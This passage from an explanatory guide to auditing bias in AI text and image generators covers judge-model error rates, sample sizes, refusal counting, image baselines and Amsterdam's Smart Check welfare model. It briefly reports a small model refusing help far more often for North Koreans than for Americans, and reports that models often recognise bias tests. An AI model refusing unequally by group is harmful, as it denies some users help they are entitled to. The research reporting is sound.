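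When bias is rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If that rate were 4%, the same 670 flags would imply that 3.1% of outputs were biased, and if it were 6%, only 0.8%. Measuring the false-flag rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 unbiased outputs with human labels. The detection rate matters less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 2.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 biased and 10 unbiased outputs, then spending the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

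The judge's error rates may also differ between groups. If it wrongly flags 6% of unbiased answers to women and 5% of those to men, it will report a gap of about one percentage point even when the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same problem when researchers use one calibration set to compare two models. It recommends publishing the judge's error rates, the size of the calibration set and confidence intervals, and stating which sources of randomness the intervals cover. An auditor comparing groups should report all of this separately for each group.

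### How many outputs an audit needs

Rare bias also requires large samples. For an audit with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of outputs needed per group is approximately:

7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates of biased output. To tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 outputs per group.

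That sample size assumes perfect labels. The judge in the example would flag 5.85% of one group's outputs and 6.7% of the other's. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.85 and false flags increase, so the required sample rises to about 12,800 outputs per group. It rises further if many outputs answer the same request, as it does when a paired test reuses profiles.

### Whether short tests predict longer writing

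Because open-ended audits take so much work, developers often use short tests with fixed answers. These tests may not be valid, meaning they may not measure what they are said to measure. A score can be perfectly repeatable without being valid, a distinction that *BiAxisBias* (2026) takes from educational testing. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 bias tests and found that 61 examined only a general-purpose model, not any use of it. They knew of no study of generated text that showed a clear relationship between bias in such a model and bias in its uses.

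Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether gender bias in short tests was related to gender bias in longer texts, using three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The short tests included asking whether a pronoun referred to, for example, a physician or a secretary, and measuring whether a male or female word was more likely to follow the name of an occupation. The models also wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. The researchers classified each text as about a man or a woman by counting pronouns.

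The researchers scored the short tests and the writing tasks on three measures: how closely the results followed occupational stereotypes, how far they were from an equal split between men and women, and how far they leaned towards men overall. Among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every short test. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in two of the nine combinations of task and measure, while a model picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in about three. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories did not predict a good result for customer descriptions.

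With so few models, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship, and the models are now old. But Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, reached a similar conclusion with ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They adapted the multiple-choice benchmark BBQ so that both formats covered the same situations. In one situation, a man and a woman both leave graduate school, one to marry and adopt children and the other for a new job. In the multiple-choice version, the model is asked which of them chose a different career, but it isn't given enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". In the story version, the two are left unidentified, and the researchers ask the model to continue the story and check whether it makes the woman the one who leaves to start a family.

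The models wrote neutral stories only 49% to 69% of the time, and their stories followed a stereotype more often than they contradicted one, by 10 to 25 percentage points. Models with less bias on the multiple-choice questions did not write less biased stories. The two scores had no detectable relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to do better on the questions and worse on the stories. GPT-4 labelled the stories. The researchers had confirmed that it was 97% accurate on short passages, but had not confirmed its accuracy on long stories.

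Short tests may not even give consistent results. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, found that trivial changes in prompt wording accounted for most of the variation in question-and-answer scores. These changes could reverse the direction of a bias and alter how the models ranked. When the researchers instead had models converse with one another under different stated identities, each model showed a stable pattern of treatment. This is more encouraging than the disagreement among Lum and colleagues' writing tasks, but the method still doesn't test conversations with customers. A short test can reveal problems worth investigating, but a good score does not show that a product is free of bias.

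### Models that reject stereotypes but reproduce them

Less obvious questions can reveal stereotypes that a model rejects when asked directly. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) starts from GPT-4's excellent results on existing benchmarks. On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time.

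The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. They gave the model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group names after each. In a typical answer, GPT-4 put "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in science. The score is the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype, added together, minus 1. Here it is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. When the choice was between "black" and "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to black and all eight pleasant ones to white, a score of 1.

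Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to choose between two people, for example which one should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. These choices also followed stereotypes, though less strongly. GPT-4, for instance, tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one.

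One weakness of the word test is that "black" and "white" are also colours with old associations, and the effect was smaller when the researchers used African names. The decision tasks gave the models no relevant information, so a model could avoid stereotypes only by refusing or choosing at random. Real requests usually contain more. Newer models may also behave differently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some of this bias. The results still show that a model's rejection of a stereotype is poor evidence about what it will write, especially since models often recognise a bias test, as they did in paired tests of decisions.

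### Searching for questions that produce bias

If biased answers are rare in ordinary use, an auditor can search for the requests that produce them. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. One model writes each question in several versions, such as a request from a "male" or "female" company founder. The model under test answers each version three times, and a judge compares all the answers together. The program keeps the questions that produce the most bias, rewrites the others and looks for new topics.

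The judge scores bias from 1 to 5, and the researchers then reduce the score in three situations where a difference may be less troubling:

- The group is relevant to the question, as in some requests for health information.
- The model mentions a stereotype in order to discuss it.
- The difference arises because the model refused to answer one version.

For example, a bias score of 4 falls to 0.8 if the model fully acknowledges the bias, and to 2 if the difference comes from a refusal. It stays at 4 if no adjustment applies. Earlier methods often treated a model that warned about a stereotype the same as one that repeated it.

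The researchers removed poor questions by hand and put the remaining 407, about sex, race and religion, to nine models from 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the least bias, and Grok 4 and Qwen3 the most. When asked for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares among three people, Grok 4 gave a male founder 40% and final authority over key decisions. It gave a female founder an equal third and a role in team building and investor relations. More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one model. When names replaced explicit statements such as "I am a female founder", the bias scores fell by about 40%.

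These figures do not measure how often users encounter bias, because the search deliberately selected questions that produce it. The OpenAI audit estimates how common bias is but would need very large samples to find every kind. An auditor can use the search to find problem topics, then estimate how common the problem is in real requests on those topics. Staab and colleagues spent about $150 per trait to create the questions and at most about $8 per trait to test another model.

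### Differences in tone and unequal refusals

A model can also show bias in how it helps, even if it writes no stereotypes. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. They put 30 questions to each model from eight kinds of user, who stated their age group, sex and whether they were born in the United States or had immigrated. Neither model refused to answer, but GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. Llama's tone varied more widely between groups.

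Someone who repeatedly gets tentative advice may act less boldly than someone who gets the same advice stated confidently. But the word counts cannot show whether the hedging was unhelpful or whether any user would notice it. The GPT-4 version dates from early 2024, and the researchers collected only one answer per model for each combination of question and user. The results are a reason to measure tone, but they cannot be used to estimate how much it differs in current products.

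Refusals create the opposite problem, because many audits remove them before scoring. Kashif and colleagues examined the effect of this step with three small models, which answered questions about Americans and North Koreans with and without symptoms of mental illness. Some questions concerned attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person. Others asked whether to provide help, such as housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it did so much more often for North Koreans:

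| Questions | Refused for North Koreans | Refused for Americans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Providing help | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

An audit that discards refusals cannot detect that a model refuses more often for some groups than for others. Kashif and colleagues found that including the refusals made the results more misleading. They tried two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four judge models, and none identified the unequal refusals. The tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased. For the attitude questions, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans when refusals were excluded, but 2.03 times as often when they were included. The model therefore appeared to treat North Koreans better, even though it refused more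 often for them.

A better judge would not solve this, because reading one answer at a time does not show which group the model refuses more often. The auditor has to count refusals by group before removing them, and then report bias among the remaining answers separately. Kashif and colleagues also suggest a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer. The first version of the refusal filter missed twenty of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Leaving them out would have reduced the ratio for questions about help from 1.76 to 1.15.

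All the refusals came from one small model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current products. Any audit that drops refusals has the same flaw. Staab and colleagues' search partly shares it, because it halves the score of a difference caused by a refusal, although it records refusals separately.

### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided the labelling problem by having models classify text instead of writing it. For each of a dozen tasks, they generated about 1,000 sentences with a blank for a name, then filled the blanks with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies, or countries and territories. Sixteen models with downloadable weights classified the completed sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

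Each sentence contains enough evidence to settle the classification. For example, a government whose funding claims proved false when its partners checked them is not credible, whether it is Sweden's or Algeria's. It is therefore an error if the answer changes when only the name changes. The researchers measured how much more favourable the answers for each name were than the average for all names of that type, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary between names).

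| Comparison | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians by position | Left and centre: +0.040 | Right and far right: −0.052 |
| Politicians by sex | Women: +0.075 | Men: −0.019 |
| Countries | Western industrialised: +0.277 | Global South: −0.053 |
| Companies | Western: +0.045 | Global South: −0.023 |

The political gap was consistent but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Individual names differed much more. Donald Trump scored −0.87, Joe Biden +0.37 and Jacinda Ardern +0.55. Among countries, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Scores also depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored slightly higher than others when the task was to judge leadership, and Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average when the task was to find breaches of international law.

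Prompts in Chinese or Russian produced smaller differences than prompts in English but did not reverse the preference for Western countries. Russia and China scored lower in their own languages. Larger models showed larger differences. Training models to follow instructions reduced the differences without changing their direction.

Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test on news articles, social media posts and other real texts to check whether generated sentences were a fair substitute. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, scores from real and generated text had correlations between 0.74 and 0.98. However, the researchers warn against applying the results to open-ended writing, and they did not test closed models such as GPT or Gemini. The design holds the text constant but does not control for the politicians' reputations, so some of the difference between left and right may reflect what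 the models have learned about particular politicians, such as past scandals, rather than their ideology.

### The dispute over what counts as bias

Measuring bias requires defining how an unbiased model would behave, and 22% of the tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed did not make this definition clear. One test had models fill in the country in a sentence about where pirates come from, and counted a preference for Somalia over Austria as ethnic bias, even though Austria has no coast. A model could pass only by ignoring that fact, but a model that links Somalis with piracy whenever they are mentioned would do real harm.

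People who favour equal treatment argue that a model can't learn anything about an individual user from a group's average, and that a woman who asks for career advice has not asked what most women do. The current make-up of an occupation may also reflect past exclusion, and a model that copies it in millions of stories could help to preserve it. The case is stronger when a model guesses someone's sex or race from a name, because the guess will sometimes be wrong.

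People who favour accuracy reply that some differences are real and useful. Disease risks vary between groups, and a doctor who ignored those differences would give worse care. A company that asks a model to describe 100 typical customers wants them to resemble its actual customers. If most of its customers are women, an even split between men and women may look fair but would give the company false information.

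The choice of standard can reverse a result. Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation, and three models each write 100 stories about people who do it. Lum and colleagues' measure of distance from an equal split is the difference between the shares of men and women:

| Stories about women | Distance from an equal split | Distance from the real share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 30 points |
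| 80 of 100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 98 of 100 | 0.96 | 18 points |

The first model is best on equal treatment but worst on accuracy. The third, which exaggerates a real difference, fails both standards and does worse than the second on each. An auditor who finds exaggeration can therefore report a problem without choosing between the standards. In other cases, the purpose of the text is a reasonable guide to which standard to use. Accuracy suits a description of the workforce, while equal treatment suits advice to an individual or a children's story.

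Equal treatment may not produce equal harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that people remember information that confirms what they already believe. If a model writes equally negative text about two groups, the group that already has a bad reputation may suffer more. An auditor who accepts this argument would set a stricter limit for some groups than for others. People who favour equal treatment would regard that as bias.

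Political neutrality raises the same dispute. One argument for treating all sides alike is that people of every political view use these models, and a developer has no mandate to favour one view. If a model rates the same statement as less credible when a conservative makes it, a news service using the model would mislead its readers whatever their politics. Those who put accuracy first can reply that politicians and parties differ in their records. If one politician has made more false claims than another, a fact-checking model that finds equal numbers for both is wrong. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that some of the differences they measured may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

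Their method works best when the text already settles the answer, because a politician's record is then irrelevant. Most open-ended requests require more judgement. If a user asks for profiles of two politicians, a harsher profile of one may reflect bias or that person's conduct. An auditor can reduce the ambiguity with mirrored requests, such as asking for the strongest case for and against the same policy, or attributing the same documented act to politicians of different parties. Checking the factual claims separately helps to distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate but unwelcome one. Someone must still decide which positions are true opposites, and people on each side may disagree about that.

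## Measuring bias in generated images

A written story can leave out a character's race, but a realistic picture of a person always shows an apparent age, sex and skin colour. An image generator has to supply these even when the prompt doesn't mention them. The usual audit therefore starts by counting who appears:

1. The auditor writes neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a pilot", that specify neither sex nor race.
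2. The auditor generates many images for each prompt, often 100 or more, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time.
3. People or software label each person's apparent sex, age, and race or skin tone.
4. The auditor compares each group's share of the images with a baseline, such as its share of the workforce.

Small changes in the wording of a neutral prompt can alter the gender balance of the generated images. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 images with two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI's generator produced a man for 99% of the requests for "a human being" but for only 27.5% of those for "someone". An auditor should use several wordings and report the results for each separately.

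Auditors should also report how many images they discarded. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) replaced every image in which their software found no face. They did this most often for prompts that asked for a fearful person, because several models drew people covering their faces with their hands. If such failures are more common for one group, an audit of the remaining images will undercount that group.

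### Labelling people who do not exist

Unlike job applicants, people in generated images cannot state their own race, so race labels record only how they look to an observer. In a test by Wei and colleagues, 19 human raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. The researchers merged these three groups into "Others", which made the labels more reliable but means the audit can no longer show whether a model leaves out Indian people, for example.

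Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but lighting and make-up also change pixel colour. Balestri corrected images from Google's and OpenAI's generators for lighting and matched the skin tones to the Monk scale, which has ten tones from light to dark. Software labelled about 96% of the people from both generators as white, yet for the prompt "a person" the skin in Google's images measured more than 1.6 steps darker than in OpenAI's. Google's generator drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, so make-up may explain some of the difference.

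Labelling software looks more accurate when a test leaves out groups that are hard to classify. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test on 1,832 generated faces whose race and sex were specified in the prompt. Two common labellers, FairFace and CLIP, identified race correctly 95% to 96% of the time, and DeepFace did so 88% of the time, but the test had no Latino or Middle Eastern category. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) includes a Latino category and reports average accuracy across groups of 81% for FairFace and 77% for a CLIP-based labeller.

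Labelling errors distort the counts when error rates differ by group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 generated people look White and 50 look Hispanic. If the software labels 5% of the White people as Hispanic and recognises 80% of the Hispanic people, it will report 85 Hispanic people instead of 50. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), Mucher, Pham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled some people as Hispanic whom human reviewers saw as White. The reviewers often disagreed with each other about this category. As with judge models, the auditor should check a sample of labels by hand and publish the error rates for each group.

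### How the baseline decides the verdict

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download. Each version drew 100 images for each of 20 occupations. Women held 9% of US pilot jobs in 2023. The three earlier versions drew between 12 and 20 women among their 100 pilots, and the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, drew two:

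| Women among 100 pilots | Compared with equal shares (50%) | Compared with US pilots (9%) | Compared with the world population (about 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 too few | 11 too many | 30 too few |
| 12 | 38 too few | 3 too many | 38 too few |
| 2 | 48 too few | 7 too few | 48 too few |

A set of images with 20 women under-represents women relative to two of the three baselines and over-represents them relative to the third. With 12 women, the difference from the workforce baseline is small enough to be due to chance. Only the newest version under-represents women relative to all three.

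For race, equal shares and the world population are also different benchmarks. Suppose a generator shows a Black person in 10 of 100 pictures of lawyers. That is twice the Black share of US lawyers, which Mucher and colleagues put at 5%. But it is below the Black share of the world population, which Wei and colleagues estimate at about 17%, and well below the 25% that equal shares among four groups would require.

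No official statistics on race cover the whole world. Wei and colleagues made their own estimates, mainly by assigning each country's population to one group, and used census data for mixed countries such as the United States. They estimate that about 11% of people are White, but this figure depends on choices such as counting Latin America under "Others".

A workforce statistic may not match the prompt either. Gupta and Brown point out that women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers, and a prompt for "a cleaner" could mean either group. Their models drew 8% to 20% women, which is too few by either figure. A generator that drew 40% women would show too many for janitors and building cleaners but far too few for maids and housekeepers.

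Auditors can reasonably choose a baseline based on the purpose of the images, as they can for text. Workforce shares suit a picture of an industry as it is today, and equal shares suit a careers poster. Neither baseline suits a historical scene, such as the German soldiers from the Second World War that Google's Gemini drew as racially diverse in 2024.

### A method borrowed from discrimination law

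Mucher and colleagues argue that a US public body would take a legal risk if it required a generator to meet racial targets, because the Supreme Court has rejected racial balancing. They looked for an alternative in discrimination law, where a neutral fact that correlates with race, such as a person's name or neighbourhood, can serve as a proxy for it. For example, courts have accepted that refusing mortgages in certain neighbourhoods can be evidence of racial discrimination.

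The researchers chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and wrote prompts such as "A person from Baltimore". They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the apparent race of each person, and the researchers compared the results with US Census data for each occupation, place or surname.

The method keeps race out of the prompts and doesn't set a single target for all images, but it still assigns a race to every picture. Mucher and colleagues reply that the labels are used to classify pictures for an investigation, not to distribute benefits to people. They argue by analogy with legal cases about employment, housing, voting and online platforms, rather than cases about audits of generated images.

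They summarise each comparison as a distance between 0 and 1, equal to half the sum of the differences between each group's two shares. If the census shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the image shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the differences are 30, 25 and 5 points. The distance is therefore 0.30, so 30% of the images would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. With 100 images and four groups with census shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.06.

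The average distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Despite its low average, Imagen seriously underrepresented Black people. Gemini labelled only 172 of its 15,000 images as showing a Black person, and the share was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. It showed Asian people too often as chief executives and too rarely as nail technicians. In all three models, pictures of Black people resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did.

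The results depend on US Census data being a sensible comparison, although Mucher and colleagues do not recommend that generated images match the data and note that accurate shares can repeat past exclusion. The figures for Hispanic people are unreliable because of the labelling errors. The researchers chose the occupations, places and surnames where each group was most common, so the average distances do not describe ordinary use. Using the method in another country would require suitable local data, which may not exist.

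### Results for recent generators

The two commercial generators that Balestri tested in January 2026 had opposite gender defaults. Google's drew women in 94% of images, and OpenAI's drew men in 71%. Pooling the results gives 61.5% women, a figure that describes neither generator. Balestri's labelling software, DeepFace, labelled no one as Black in Google's 1,600 images and 38 people as Black in OpenAI's. DeepFace is the least accurate of the three labellers, but its errors are unlikely to account for such a large imbalance.

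Wei and colleagues tested eight downloadable models, four Western and four Chinese, with 1,000 neutral portraits from each. In six models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with about 5.3% of the world population, and four models generated none. Counting one trait at a time can miss this gap. Of the faces FLUX Schnell generated, 36% were women and 9% were Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women.

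The Chinese models had much the same biases as the Western ones. However, the Chinese model Kolors drew women 46% of the time when prompted in English and 0.3% of the time when prompted in Chinese, so auditors need to test models in the languages that customers use.

Newer versions of an image generator can be more biased than older ones. Across 20 occupations, Gupta and Brown found that men made up 77% of the people generated by the oldest Stable Diffusion version, 81% by the widely used SDXL and 70% by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, though the last did worst on pilots.

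Auditors can also examine generated video. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports racial and gender biases in OpenAI's Sora across 17 occupations and seven awards. These biases followed real disparities in who holds the jobs and wins the awards, so Sora might score well when compared with the actual workforce but badly when compared with equal shares for each group.

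### What counting misses

Counting how many men and women appear in generated images can't measure bias when the prompt specifies the person's sex. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations. Each pair of images started from the same random noise, so the inputs differed only in the word for the person's sex. A vision model then described the images without mentioning sex. The researchers fixed the list of features before comparing men with women, so that they could not pick the features with the largest gaps.

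In the generated images, men were more often doing the job, while women were more often posing or idle. Women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation. The differences in activity disappeared when the prompt named no occupation, so an audit using plain portraits would miss them. Because the occupations with the largest gaps varied between generators, an audit of one generator is a poor guide to the gaps in another.

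Generated images can also differ in how attractive they make people look. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned looks. On both main automated measures of attractiveness, every generator's White faces scored higher than its Black faces. The measures might favour White faces, so the researchers also compared generated faces with photographs of real people of the same race. Relative to those photographs, White faces still gained more in score than Black faces did.

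Automated scores were less reliable for tracking change. According to these scores, Midjourney's faces moved closer to ordinary photographs between versions 6 and 8, but in human ratings the gap widened from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect decisions, in a simulated hiring exercise with 570 people. Participants who had seen generated faces chosen for their attractiveness gave real candidates lower hireability ratings and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs did not have this effect. A representational problem in generated pictures could therefore contribute to allocative harm, although the experiment used unusually attractive examples.

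Cultural errors are harder to put on a list in advance. For *Imagining the Far East* (Lan, An and colleagues, 2025), 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea used DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3 to draw an attractive East Asian woman. They made 675 images and found 43.7% satisfactory. In interviews, they described 18 kinds of bias, which the researchers sorted into four patterns:

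| Pattern | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | Heavy make-up, sharp cheekbones, broad smiles |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | Revealing clothes, or a young, slim woman when the user asked for someone older or plump |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | A mother wearing a kimono in a park, or a Japanese woman in Chinese dress |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

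Software that labels race and sex would probably have labeled most of these pictures as Asian women and flagged no problems. But the participants' complaints mix errors with matters of taste. Anyone who knows the region can check whether the clothes are Japanese or Chinese, but how thick eyebrows should be is a matter of preference. Participants generally preferred fair skin and counted tanned skin as a bias, while an auditor concerned about prejudice against darker skin might object to a model that always produced fair skin. The participants were mostly young and all college-educated, and the researchers had asked them to look for bias. The study is therefore a good source of problems to test for, but it cannot show how common they are.

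Viewers' approval is a poor test of whether an image is free of stereotypes. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025), 17 people compared generated images with what they had imagined and often found the stereotyped ones closer to their expectations. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found that standard bias measures agreed only partly with users' ratings of five generators. An auditor who uses both bias measures and user ratings should report them separately.

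### Whether viewers can read a summary portrait

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) tried to show a model's bias in one picture, because most people won't read a table of distances. Their program generates many portraits from a prompt such as "a doctor", discards those that do not face forward, and lines up the eyes in the rest. It then takes the median colour at each point to produce one blended face. They made 40 of these blended portraits with SDXL, and software labelled 34 of them as men. The portraits for criminal and marginalised groups had darker skin than the others.

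The researchers then showed 291 US adults either the portraits or a table of the same model's results. Both groups recognised the main patterns, such as darker skin for criminal roles and lighter skin for white-collar ones. People looked at the portraits for an average of 56 seconds and at the table for 83. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the patterns. The study had no control group that saw neither, so its results cannot separate what people learned from what they already believed about AI.

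Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the patterns than Republicans who saw the table (3.90 versus 3.02 on a five-point scale). This was one of two significant results among 114 tests of whether the format affected some groups differently. At the study's 1% threshold, chance would produce about one, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

A blended portrait also hides variation. A model that draws 60% men and one that draws 95% men could yield similar portraits, and blending removes most of the differences in pose, objects and setting that Chakraborty and colleagues measured. Ding and colleagues warn that a portrait published without explanation could reinforce the stereotype it was meant to expose. An auditor who uses such a portrait should print the counts and a few of the original images beside it.

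## Correcting the bias an audit finds

After an audit finds bias, the system's owner can make changes at several points, from the training data to how staff use the output. Any of these changes can shift a disparity to a group or measure that the first audit did not cover, so the system needs a new audit after each one.

| Where | Typical fix | Why it needs a fresh audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add records from a neglected group, correct wrong labels or give some records more weight | The model learns new rules, which can help one group at another's expense |
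| Training | Penalise the model when its internal calculations reveal a person's group | The disparity may not move, or accuracy may collapse |
| Model internals | Neutralise the part of those calculations that represents race or sex | The edit covers only the traits the developer chose |
| Prompt | Tell the model to ignore race, or to show a range of people | The instruction may fail in a new context, or apply where it makes no sense |
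| Decision threshold | Move the score at which the system flags or selects people | The number of mistakes changes in every group |
| Human review | Have staff check the output before anyone acts on it | Staff have biases of their own |

An employer who rents a hiring tool can usually reach only the last three. Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct way to equalise results, but US law forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

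### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of the published advice on building a fair system, and it let outsiders examine the result. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. It gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and internal documents. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the figures. The same investigation produced an article in MIT Technology Review, available as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and one in the Dutch newspaper Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*.

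Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a higher proportion of faulty applications. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

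The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

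An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some of the algorithm's inputs, then in March 2022 called for the whole experiment to stop. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### The bias in testing

The city chose to compare the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

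| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. Going by the percentages, investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Fairness measures conflict when groups differ in this way. On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women.

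The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which owners rarely do before introducing a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

#### The reweighting

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality, by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

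weight = records expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ records observed

Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases, 200 from group A and 800 from group B, and investigators found a problem in 200 of the 1,000. If group and outcome were unrelated, they would have found a problem in 20% of each group's cases.

| | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, problem found | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
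| Group A, no problem | 140 | 160 | 1.14 |
| Group B, problem found | 140 | 160 | 1.14 |
| Group B, no problem | 660 | 640 | 0.97 |

The weights change the problem rate from 30% in group A and 17.5% in group B to 20% in both. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate traits typical of group A with problems. Amsterdam's weights similarly lowered the rate for non-Western applicants and raised it for other applicants.

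The fix succeeded on the city's measure, as the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong (the last row of the first table) had grown substantially. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city had not checked its effect on parents.

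#### The live pilot

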